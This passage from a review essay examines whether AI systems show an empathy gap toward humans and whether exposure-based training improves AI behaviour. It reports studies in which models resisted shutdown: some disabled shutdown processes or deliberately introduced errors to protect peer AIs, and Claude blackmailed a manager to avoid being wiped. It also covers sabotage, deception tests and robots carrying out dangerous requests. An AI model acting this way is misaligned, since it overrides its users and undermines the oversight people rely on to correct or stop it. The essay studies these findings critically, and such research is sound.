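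Knowing about other people's friendships may have a similar effect. *Indirect Contact and Collective Action Among Disadvantaged Groups* (Shum, Mylett and colleagues, 2025) combined eight unpublished studies of 2,182 people, including Hong Kong students, sexual minorities in Germany and Canada, and African Americans. Those who knew of or had seen more friendly contact between their group and the advantaged one were somewhat less inclined toward collective action (a correlation of about −0.14), including both ordinary and radical protest. All eight studies came from the paper's own research group, and because they measured contact and action at the same time, they too leave open which affects the other.

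### Being heard

What the advantaged person says may matter more than how friendly they are. Shum and colleagues describe earlier research in which a friendly partner from the advantaged group openly condemned the inequality between the groups. In one study, this kind of contact no longer reduced people's willingness to act, and in two others it made them more willing. Reimer and Sengupta also cite research linking contact to more support for change among people who felt that members of the advantaged group had listened to them and thought them competent.

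In *The Power of Being Heard* (2012), Bruneau and Saxe paired Mexican immigrants with white Americans in Arizona, and Palestinians with Israelis, for short online exchanges. One person wrote about the difficulties of life in their society, and the other summarised the account. White Americans and Israelis felt warmer toward the other group after summarising. The attitudes of Mexican immigrants and Palestinians improved more when they wrote the account and someone from the more powerful group summarised it. Palestinians who wrote about the same subject without an Israeli partner showed no improvement.

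These two small studies of brief exchanges measured attitudes, not collective action or lasting changes in behaviour. Still, they suggest the same exercise can suit one side and not the other. Most perspective-taking programmes ask everyone to imagine or listen, but members of a disadvantaged group may already spend much of their time working out what more powerful people think. A better programme for them might start by having the other side listen.

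## Do AI systems show an empathy gap toward humans?

Exposure to people or their stories can narrow an empathy gap only where one exists. In an AI system, a gap would mean giving less weight to a human's interests than to those of another AI or a robot in the same situation:

gap = weight given to the AI's interests − weight given to the human's interests

To measure an empathy gap, researchers have to give a system the same choice twice and change only whether a human or an AI stands to lose. The resulting score is positive if the system favors AIs and negative if it favors humans. A system that harms a person hasn't necessarily shown a gap, because it might have treated an AI just as badly.

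This definition concerns behaviour. A system can act with concern, for example by giving something up to protect a person, whether or not it feels anything. The evidence so far is also about behaviour, and nearly all of it comes from large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### The argument from vulnerable bodies

Some neuroscientists think real concern depends on having a body that can be harmed. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio object that researchers usually treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They argue that an intelligent agent should have self-preservation as its own overriding goal, as living things do. According to the blog SelfAwarePatterns (2019), Man and Damasio want machines to keep themselves within a narrow range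 of suitable conditions, which would give the machines an artificial equivalent of feeling.

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, apply this idea to empathy in *Science Robotics* (2023). They say that work on artificial empathy has focused on recognising and displaying feelings but neglected having them, and that this promotes sociopathic behaviour. In their view, protecting people requires AI that is artificially vulnerable and fully empathic. A machine with nothing to lose might recognise suffering without caring about it.

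Vulnerability can't be enough by itself, though. The Manchester United supporters all had bodies that could get hurt, yet most of those who met the man in the Liverpool shirt didn't help him. A similar body may not be necessary either, since British readers expressed concern for animals after reading a story about a lizard. Giving a machine a goal of self-preservation could also bring its interests into conflict with ours.

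On the opposing view, language models start with human patterns of concern because they learn from human writing, which is full of people looking after each other. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) adds that developers and users select AI systems for being helpful, so these systems have no intrinsic reason to dominate or exterminate humans. The remaining danger it describes is that an AI could accidentally harm other people while pursuing its users' goals.

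### Who is "we"?

Language models tend to write more favourably about "we" than "they", as people do. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had each of 77 language models produce 2,000 sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". Software classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Of the 56 models that could simply continue the text, 52 wrote more positively about "we" and 50 wrote more negatively about "they". Overall, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher for "we", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher for "they". In human text from the web, the corresponding figures were 68% and 70%. Models trained further on people's preferences, as most chatbots are, tended to show less favouritism.

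This is good evidence that models learn human favouritism from text, but not that they favour AIs. "We" in these sentences can be any human group, such as a company apologising to a customer. A model with this bias might just as easily favour humans over machines.

### Splitting points

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested the agent–human boundary more directly in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*. They simulated 64 agents, each controlled by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. An agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns. In one version, the middle column gave each recipient 12 points, and each step to the left generally moved one point from the second recipient to the first.

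When both groups consisted of agents, the average choice between an ingroup member and an outgroup member was column 4.2, close to a split of 15 and 9. When the agents learned that the other group was entirely human, the average was 6.7, which was close to an even split and statistically indistinguishable from their choices between two members of the same group. Two other versions with different trade-offs gave similar results.

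These agents appeared to favour their own group over other agents but treat humans fairly. Wang and colleagues warn that this fairness depends on the agents believing that the humans are real. The result is also hard to interpret because the instructions described every agent as a pupil at a boarding school. One agent explained a lopsided split by saying it wanted to support a classmate. So the favouritism may have had nothing to do with the agents being AIs, and the word "human" may have prompted the model to be fair.

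Favouritism in such games may also be shallow. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) found that an arbitrary group name produced 6 to 9 points of favouritism, largely because the agents gave up nothing by allocating points. The researchers also gave agents scripted histories of how their group had behaved. After a history of equal treatment, favouritism was about zero, and after a history of favouring the other group, agents favoured it too. This happened in all fifteen models, so the agents seem mostly to copy their group's past behaviour.

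Language models often cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 28.5% of the time when their partners kept changing, while the model Qwen always cooperated. But comparing models with human players can't show whether a model would treat an AI partner better than a human one.

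### Loyalty or a taste for a style?

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found what looks like favouritism toward AIs. They gave five language models pairs of descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one by a person and one by a language model, and asked which item to recommend. Thirteen research assistants also chose between such pairs. The table shows how often each chose the item with the AI-written description:

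| Item | Writer | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Paper | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Film | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Product | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Paper | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Film | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

Bad human writing probably doesn't explain the difference on products, since people usually didn't choose the AI's version. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) add in *Reply to Yu et al* that experts typically write product descriptions and abstracts. However, only six people judged each kind of item, so the human percentages are rough.

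The bigger problem is that nobody told the models who had written each description. Yu (2025) points out in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that the models may have favored a certain style rather than AI authorship itself.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the same data to test whether models favored their own descriptions over other models'. He could do this because each of the five models had both written and judged descriptions. For products, they chose their own descriptions 78.8% of the time and other models' 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of item, the advantage for a model's own text was about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The test would very probably have detected an advantage of 5 points. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the question because he runs a company that sells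 measurements of how AI systems describe brands, but his figures come from public data.

A shared preference among AI models for AI-written prose could hurt people even if the models don't favor AIs as a group. For example, when a model chooses between two advertisements, someone who wrote their own might lose sales to a competitor who paid for an AI to write one.

When models do see a label, they favour humans. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used 30 short passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in English translation, and 30 by GPT-4. Thirteen models and 556 people judged which passage in each pair better matched a given style. This is how often they chose GPT-4's:

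| Labels | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 55% |
| Correct | 30% | 48% |
| Swapped | 64% | 62% |

Swapping the labels changed the models' choices by 34 percentage points and people's by 14. The models also favoured text labelled as human when the only labels were "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain the result. Haverals and Martin think that models have absorbed people's low opinion of machine-made art. This preference is the opposite of what we would expect if models were loyal to other AIs, although judging prose isn't the same as caring about its author.

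A model's stated opinions can also be a poor guide to what it does. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight models to rate their trust in human experts and in algorithms. On a scale from 1 to 100, the average ratings were 5 to 31 points higher for the humans. The models then saw ten predictions from each and had to bet on either the expert or the algorithm. They bet on the algorithm more often, even though each side had the better record in half of the trials. For predictions about students' performance, they chose the algorithm 70% of the time. These models date from 2024, and the study measured trust rather than concern, but a test of concern that only asks for ratings could mislead in the same way.

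### Whose life counts for more?

One study did find partiality toward AIs. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between hypothetical outcomes and used the answers to estimate how much of one thing a model would trade for another. For each thing, the researchers fitted a curve of this kind:

value of N units = a + b × ln(N)

GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of many humans, including the average middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. This fits the definition of an empathy gap, at least for hypothetical choices.

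But this method can turn modest differences in value into extreme exchange rates. If two things have the same b and their values of a differ by d, one unit of the more valuable thing trades for e^(d/b) units of the other. If b were 0.5, a difference of 1 would give a rate of about 7 to 1, and a difference of 2 would give about 55 to 1. GPT-4o's choices also put lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. The apparent preference for AIs is one of several strange rankings, and it is unclear whether GPT-4o would act on any of them.

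In *ABHBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models, including GPT-4o and other older ones, dilemmas in which they had to choose between one human life and one android (a humanlike robot). The models answered each dilemma 118 times, and all twelve sacrificed the android to save the human in at least 94% of their answers.

In another dilemma, a model could shoot an android to get information needed to keep humans safe, and seven of the twelve models usually refused. When the researchers presented a similar choice through images and dialogue from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, ten of the twelve never shot. The models might also refuse to shoot a person for information, so without that comparison, the refusals aren't evidence that they favor androids over humans.

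On the benchmark's combined score, nine models fell on the side that Li and colleagues describe as putting self-preservation ahead of deference to humans, most of them narrowly. But the score is also hard to interpret because it rewards obedience, even in a scene where the person giving orders is a danger to a child. GPT-4.1 always protected the child and had the lowest obedience score, while GPT-4o mini usually obeyed and protected the child in fewer than 10% of cases.

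Some newer models act to protect other AIs. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, researchers told models about their past interactions with another model but never asked them to protect it. All the models they tested, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes protected it anyway, for example by disabling a shutdown process or deliberately introducing errors into their answers. Rates reached 99% in some cases, and models did more to protect peers that had been cooperative.

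According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents, or something like solidarity among AIs. If a human were in the same danger, a general aversion to harm should lead a model to protect the human too, while solidarity among AIs would not. Either way, the results are a serious safety concern because the models overrode their users' instructions. But the results don't show that the models would protect an AI more than a person.

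### When language models control robots

Dispositions that a model learned from text may now govern physical action. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* that general-purpose models that can process images can control robots without task-specific training. Yet developers train and test these models for safety almost entirely in chat and other virtual settings.

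A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still carry them out with a robot. Sun and colleagues tested seven recent models on five dangerous requests, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup, or stabbing an object that turned out to be a baby doll. The models refused 73% of these requests in text. When they saw the scene through cameras and directed a simulated robot's grippers, they refused 19%. Six of them also controlled a real robot this way and refused in 18% of 612 trials.

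Much of this drop seems to come from models failing to notice danger. GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll as a doll. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to pour them together in 18 of those. No model mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in any of the 174 attempts to put the can on the burner. When models refused, before moving, to stab the doll, about half the time it was because the doll might be a real baby, which suggests some caution about harming a person.

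But missing information can't be the whole explanation. When Sun and colleagues gave models a list of the objects and asked them to write a plan for the robot, the models refused most requests involving the can, a screwdriver in a toaster or a power bank in water. When the models had the same list but controlled the robot, they never refused those requests. The output format might contribute. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) points out that robot software typically needs commands in a fixed format, and that models refuse less reliably when they have to answer in one.

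*HarvestBench* (2026) comes closer to testing concern, because the nine models steering a machine had to give something up to avoid killing animals in its way. GPT-5.6 Terra hit 0.4% of the animals, while GPT-4o mini hit 98.8%. Models ran over wild animals more often than farm animals, which suggests that they were protecting someone's property more than showing compassion. When the instructions no longer mentioned moral behaviour, models almost always ran the animals over.

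These robot tests measure willingness to cause harm, but they can't show an empathy gap because they don't put a human and a robot in the same danger. Researchers could adapt *HarvestBench* to do this in simulation by placing a person, another robot or a rock in the machine's path and imposing the same penalty for avoiding each. A model that accepted the penalty to spare the robot more often than to spare the person would show a gap. A model that ran over all three would be indifferent, which could be just as dangerous but would need a different remedy.

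## What has training by exposure done to AI behaviour toward people?

Researchers have tried methods on AI systems similar to those used on people. They have described good and bad contact in prompts, asked models to imagine how readers will feel, and trained models on stories about AIs that behave well. Others have changed a system's internals, either by making a model process "you" and "Bob" more similarly or by linking the needs of simulated agents.

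None of these experiments compared how a system treats humans with how it treats AIs, so none measured an empathy gap. The work on contact and perspective-taking measured offensive language and prejudice between human groups. Later studies measured deception, blackmail and other harmful behaviour. These are closer to the subject, but a system can behave well for reasons other than concern.

### Simulated contact

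Raj, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bias, Building Bridges*, tested the contact hypothesis on three language models. They asked each model questions such as whether the user should collaborate with deaf students on a project. In some versions, the user first said they had always been in class with deaf students and admired their dedication. In others, the user said they had found them distracting. The prompts covered nearly 600 descriptions of people, five settings such as school and sport, and six principles (Allport's four conditions plus extended and online contact).

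The researchers counted an answer as biased if it turned the group away, by saying no to collaborating or yes to avoiding. These are the shares of biased answers to the yes-or-no questions:

| Model | No contact mentioned | Good contact | Bad contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 27.5% | 18.8% | 38.0% |
| Tulu | 10.0% | 4.3% | 14.2% |
| NousHermes | 32.4% | 17.5% | 42.8% |

The pattern fits the contact hypothesis, but it has a simpler explanation. A user who admires some classmates and asks whether to work with them has largely answered the question already, so even an unprejudiced adviser would say yes more often to this user than to one who finds the same classmates distracting.

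The other questions are even harder to interpret. When models had to choose between "likely" and "unlikely", or "mostly" and "rarely", 45% to 50% of their answers counted as biased, regardless of contact. But half of the prompts were about including people and half about excluding them, so a model that always chose the same word would score exactly 50%. These figures may reflect a tendency to repeat the same word more than prejudice.

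Raj and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA 2 on thousands of these prompts, each paired with the unbiased answer. Biased answers to new prompts fell sharply, in one test from 41.6% to 2.4%. Training on prompts about some characteristics, such as disability, age and gender, also reduced biased answers about others, such as race and religion.

However, the training material contained the answers, so the training was more like giving pupils the answer key to a prejudice survey than introducing them to another group. The answers also followed the same rule for every group, which was to say yes to including people and no to excluding them. A model that had learned only this rule would do well on groups it hadn't seen in training.

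A better test is BBQ, a separate set of questions that test whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it lacks information. Accuracy rose from 36% to between 39% and 44% across the eight versions of the training. Guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%. On questions about disability, accuracy fell slightly in all eight versions. Overall, the training carried over to an unfamiliar format, but the gain was much smaller than on the researchers' own questions.

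### Imagining the reader

Perspective-taking is easier to turn into a prompt, because the original method was already a written instruction. In *Walking in Others' Shoes*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) adapted the imagine-other and imagine-self instructions that Batson and colleagues used in 1997. A model writes an answer, then treats it as a public comment and lists five possible audiences from different backgrounds. It describes how each audience would feel on reading the comment, or how the model itself would feel in their place, and revises the answer accordingly.

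They tested this on ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) and GLM, a Chinese model, using 1,604 prompts chosen because they tended to produce offensive text. The table shows the share of answers that a separate model classified as toxic:

| Method | ChatGPT | GLM |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to avoid toxic content | 2.52% | 5.76% |
| Plain request to revise the answer | 1.16% | 1.91% |
| Revision using scores from an outside toxicity detector | 0.52% | 1.25% |
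| Imagine how readers feel, then revise | 0.26% | 1.03% |
| Imagine being the readers, then revise | 0.28% | 1.13% |

The most informative comparison is with a plain request to revise, because it shows what imagining readers adds to a second attempt. Asking ChatGPT to imagine readers left over three-quarters fewer toxic answers than simply asking it to revise. Part of that gain may come from the extra writing, since the model writes several paragraphs about its answer before revising it. To isolate the effect of imagining readers, the control condition would have to include equally long comments on something else, such as the answer's grammar.

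Telling the AI to imagine how readers feel worked about as well as telling it to imagine being the readers. The second instruction can distress people, but that distress has no obvious counterpart in AI systems.

The evidence on bias is weaker. Xu and colleagues measured how respectfully ChatGPT's texts described different racial groups. Prompting ChatGPT to imagine how readers feel reduced the difference between groups from 0.053 to 0.014, but simply asking it to revise reduced the difference almost as much, to 0.017. The revised texts also became much more positive about all groups, and the researchers warn that small differences in positivity may not reflect real discrimination. Results on bias were mixed for three open-source models. Revised answers also sometimes strayed from what the user had asked for, so some of the improvement may have come with a loss of usefulness.

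After fine-tuning, ChatGPT kept some of the benefit of the imagine-other exercise without having to do it. Xu and colleagues selected 800 cases in which the model had rated its revision as much less harmful than its first answer, and fine-tuned it on those pairs. When told only to avoid toxic content, the fine-tuned model was 17.5% less likely than the original to produce something toxic. But when given the full exercise, it did no better than the original, and slightly worse on toxicity.

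Later work has mostly kept to the same aims. The review *AI Awareness* (2025) presents simulated contact and perspective-taking prompts as ways to reduce societal bias. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026) uses perspective-taking prompts to help models judge what a particular kind of person would find toxic. This is closer to predicting someone's opinion than to caring about them.

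All of this concerns how models treat one group of humans compared with another. An AI could write about Hindus and Muslims with perfect fairness and still be willing to harm either group to protect itself. A system that reliably protects people might also repeat stereotypes about them.

### Making "you" and "Bob" more alike

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to directly create in AI agents the overlap between self and other that may explain the benefits of perspective-taking. They also drew on brain studies that found more overlap in unusually altruistic people and less in people with psychopathic traits.

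Their method, self-other overlap fine-tuning, has four steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they concern. One says that "you" have the goal of stealing an item and asks which room you would suggest to yourself. The other says the same about Bob.
2. Run both prompts through the model and record its internal activity at one chosen layer. This activity is a long list of numbers.
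3. Calculate a penalty from the difference between the two lists.
4. Adjust the model slightly to make the penalty smaller, and repeat with other pairs.

The penalty is

penalty = average of (activity for "you" − activity for "Bob")²

The training never shows the model an honest answer. If deception falls, it falls as a side effect of the change in internal activity.

To test this, the researchers told each model that it was in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room held an expensive object and another held a cheap one. The model and Bob both wanted to steal the expensive object, but only the model knew which room it was in. When Bob asked which room to try, sending him to the room with the cheap object counted as deception. Two further tests used a treasure hunt and an escape room. Before the fine-tuning, nearly all of the models' answers in those two tests had been deceptive.

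| Deceptive answers | Mistral (7 billion parameters) | Gemma 2 (27 billion) | CalmeRys (78 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar, original model | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Burglar, original model asked to be honest | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Burglar, after fine-tuning | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Treasure hunt, after fine-tuning | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Escape room, after fine-tuning | 59.2% | 6.6% | 0.5% |

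The effect carried over well to new stories in the two larger models but poorly in the smallest. The larger models' scores on a standard test of general ability fell slightly, from 8.8 to 8.4 and from 9.0 to 8.5 out of 10. The exact rates should be read with caution, because another version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a fall from 95.2% to 15.9% for Mistral.

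Carauleanu and colleagues found a similar effect in a simple simulated world. An agent that knew where a goal was could earn rewards by leading a second agent into a trap. After overlap training, it behaved much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive, even though deception was still rewarded.

A drop in deception doesn't show that a model has more concern for others. In the burglar test, the honest answer helps a thief. The result could also come from a kind of confusion between self and other. A model with the goal of stealing an object, if it must suggest a room to itself, will name the room with the object in it. If training makes the model process "Bob" more like "you", it may name that room to Bob as well. It would then be telling the truth because it treats Bob's question as its own, without giving any weight to his welfare.

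The researchers also checked whether the models generally confused themselves with Bob. They gave each model a story in which it and Bob had seen the same object in different places, then asked where Bob thought the object was. The two smaller models always answered correctly, and the largest was correct 95% of the time. So the models could still keep track of what Bob believed, but the test doesn't show that they gave any weight to what he wanted.

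Vaiana, one of the researchers, replied to a critic online that this is early work. He said it shows that the method reduces deception under the conditions tested, and that the researchers don't claim it beats other methods. That description is fair, because the tests were short, artificial stories and the paper leaves more realistic tasks and models with hidden intentions to future work.

The paper also suggests increasing the overlap between how a model processes its own preferences and how it processes the user's. This would come much closer to concern, but the penalty for differences between the two is the same whichever one changes. The model could therefore reduce it by giving more weight to what the user wants, or by wrongly assuming that the user wants what it wants. People often make this mistake when they imagine each other's opinions.

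### Seeing a need and sharing it

Even an accurate understanding of someone else's needs doesn't give a reason to act on them. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) separated knowing about another's needs from caring about them in simulated agents. The simulation implements part of Man's argument about vulnerable machines. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) had explored the same approach.

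Each agent has an internal state, comparable to an animal's energy level, that it must keep within a healthy range, and it learns by trial and error how to do so. Yoshida and Man connected pairs of agents in one of two ways. In what they call cognitive empathy, an agent could observe its partner's state. In what they call affective empathy, the partner's state directly affected the agent's own.

Yoshida and Man tested agents in three simple environments. In all three, the agents helped each other only when their states were linked, and an agent that could only see its partner's distress didn't learn to relieve it.

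A simplified equation shows why:

felt need = own need + c × partner's need

Here c is the strength of the link. In an invented example, an agent has a need of 2 and its partner a need of 8, and giving away some food would change these to 3 and 5. If c is 0, the agent still sees the partner's hunger, but sharing raises its own felt need from 2 to 3, so it learns to keep the food. If c is 0.5, sharing lowers its felt need from 6 to 5.5, so it learns to give.

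The researchers also built much of the result into the equation. Once a partner's hunger counts as the agent's own, the agent looks after itself by feeding the partner. The experiment doesn't show that exposure to someone in need produces concern. If anything, it suggests that exposure alone doesn't, because the agents that could only observe had enough exposure and still didn't help.

Yoshida and Man also showed that agents can learn to infer a partner's internal state from outward signs, much as people read faces. An AI would need this ability with humans, whose needs it can't read directly. But an agent affected only by the distress it detects might do just as well by looking away, as people sometimes do with upsetting stories. Because both partners in these simulations were artificial agents, the results don't show whether an AI would help a human whose needs are quite different from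 its own.

### Documents about good and bad AIs

Language models learn mostly from text, and much of the text about AI is unflattering, including stories about murderous computers and technical papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a language model has to learn to simulate the characters in its training text, including fictional robots, to predict that text accurately. If most of the AI characters are sinister, a model that must play an AI may play a sinister one.

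Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They varied the text used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most of the material about AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added AI-written documents, about 1% of the text, in which AIs faced difficult choices and behaved badly in one version and well in the other. The documents included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and passages of science fiction.

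The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own goals. Other questions were about deception, seeking power, avoiding shutdown and flattering users. The researchers counted the bad option as misaligned, which roughly means acting against what the AI's developers and users intend.

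Some questions had matching documents about similar situations, but 1,503 did not. The last column below shows the models' results on the matched questions after further training on conversations and on which answers people prefer.

| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, unmatched questions | Matched questions after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 41% |
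| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 12% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to situations the documents hadn't covered. The test of generalisation was fairly narrow, though, because the questions about those situations came from the same model as the other questions, had the same two-choice format and dealt with the same broad dangers.

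The effect of bad examples is less clear. They raised misaligned choices by only 6 points on matched questions and not at all on the others. After further training, the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, misaligned choices stayed high after further training, at about 47%.

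Good examples also worked when they were added only in about the final 1% of pretraining. After further training, 14% of choices were misaligned, close to the 12% for good examples throughout. Trying the method this way takes much less compute. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

These models were small by current standards and could only answer short questions, so the experiment measured their choices rather than their behaviour. Training each one cost about $35,000, and the researchers couldn't afford to repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

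Good examples didn't change the models' broader character much. Scores on five general personality traits, including agreeableness, barely differed between versions. A model that had become more caring in general would probably have scored higher on agreeableness. The documents may instead have taught the models how an AI should act in certain dangerous situations.

### Do stories or reasons do the work?

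Tice and colleagues also tried two collections of pure fiction, both of which reduced misaligned choices far less than the targeted documents did. One collection of 5,219 stories added a cheerful, loyal AI companion to classics such as *Huckleberry Finn*. The other followed a virtuous character known only by an invented symbol.

Anthropic had more success with fiction. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to correct a fault in the company's Claude 4 models. In one fictional test, an AI agent learns from a company's emails that a manager is about to have it wiped and is having an affair. Claude sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the plan. Other tests tempted it to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

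The researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories about AIs that live up to those values. Training on a large, carefully made collection reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations with users.

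The amount of fiction can't explain the difference between the two studies, because Anthropic's 12,000 stories contained about 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and the rewritten classics nearly 900 million. Anthropic's models were much more capable, which may have helped them apply a story to a new situation. The stories also differed. In the rewritten classics, the AI was often a minor character, and much of the text was plot and scenery. Anthropic's stories described the AI's thoughts and its reasons for acting, and showed it staying calm and setting healthy boundaries. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which of these features matter, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

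They have better evidence that reasons matter. In one set of experiments, they fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests:

| Training conversations | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None of the following | 22% |
| The AI resists temptations similar to the tests | 15% |
| The AI resists them and reasons about its values | about 3% |
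| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

Training the model on examples of good behaviour helped only a little, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Examples in which the AI also explained its values worked far better. The advice conversations did as well as the largest set of examples with about one twenty-eighth of the text, although the user faced the dilemma in them rather than the AI. The quality of these conversations mattered a great deal, as misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better.

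The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a related study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Models kept to their intended values better, including in situations the training hadn't covered, when they learned from texts explaining those values before any training on specific behaviour. This supports the same conclusion, but the study is only a partly independent check because it comes from the same company's programme.

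It is hard to tell whether any of this training increased the models' concern for people. Kutasov and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of a model that declined to blackmail the manager after training on the advice conversations. Some of its reasons were about the manager, since it objected to violating his privacy and manipulating him through threats. It also reasoned that the company had the right to shut it down, and that an AI willing to blackmail people to avoid a shutdown should be shut down. A model could decline for these last two reasons without giving the manager's welfare any weight. A test of concern would need a case where no rule or order protects the person and the AI has to give something up to help them.

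### Unfamiliar situations and later training

Training on near-copies of a test can make a model look safer than it is. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on a broader automated assessment. A model trained on advice conversations did best on that assessment. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on near-copies, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations very different from the tests it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

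A model's behaviour also depends on the role it is playing. In a version of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe. They seem to have learned how Claude behaves without always applying this to themselves. Good behaviour that depends on a name could disappear when a user gives the model another role.

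Developers usually follow these methods with more training, which could undo their effects. Much of that training is now reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good results. Kutasov and colleagues put several versions of a smaller Claude model through it, and the versions that had learned from the constitution documents kept their advantage over the one that hadn't. But this experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

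Tice and colleagues continued training their finished models on about 1.9 million harmless conversations involving multiple-choice questions and computer code. The models that had learned from good examples kept their advantage. The researchers didn't test reinforcement learning.

They lost much of it when the new material was harmful. The researchers fine-tuned all four versions on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model behave badly in general. It did so here whatever the model had learned in pretraining, and no version consistently resisted better than the others. One model that had learned from millions of documents about well-behaved AIs before its training on risky financial advice recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

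## Which lessons from human studies carry over to AI?

Contact seems to improve relations between people partly by making them less anxious, letting them become friends and changing what they think others accept. Similar exposure might affect an AI system for the same reasons, for different reasons or not at all. Much of the comparison is inference, because the relevant experiments had other purposes.

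### Anxiety, friendship and norms

Anxiety could play a part only if an AI system had an internal state that made it treat humans worse and that good experiences reduced. The system wouldn't have to feel anything. One way anxiety does harm is that it can lead people to avoid an outgroup, but this doesn't apply to a chatbot, because it answers whoever writes to it.

Researchers could look for such a state by adapting a method from *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts, one telling a model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the paired prompts and added it back while the model was writing, which made models write more about being tested. Researchers could do the same with prompts describing a human and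 an AI in identical trouble, then check whether exposure shrinks the difference and whether changing it alters how the model treats humans.

Friendship would require an AI system to keep a lasting record of a particular person and give that person's interests more weight as the record grows. Some systems keep such records. Giving that person's interests more weight might be undesirable, since a system that grew loyal to its regular users could serve them at other people's expense.

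The lesson about norms carries over most closely. Listeners to the reconciliation drama in Rwanda changed their behaviour and their idea of what was normal, while their personal beliefs stayed much the same. A language model could change in this way even without personal beliefs. It would only have to learn how AIs are expected to behave and act accordingly. Tice and colleagues interpret the effect of their documents about well-behaved AIs in this way.

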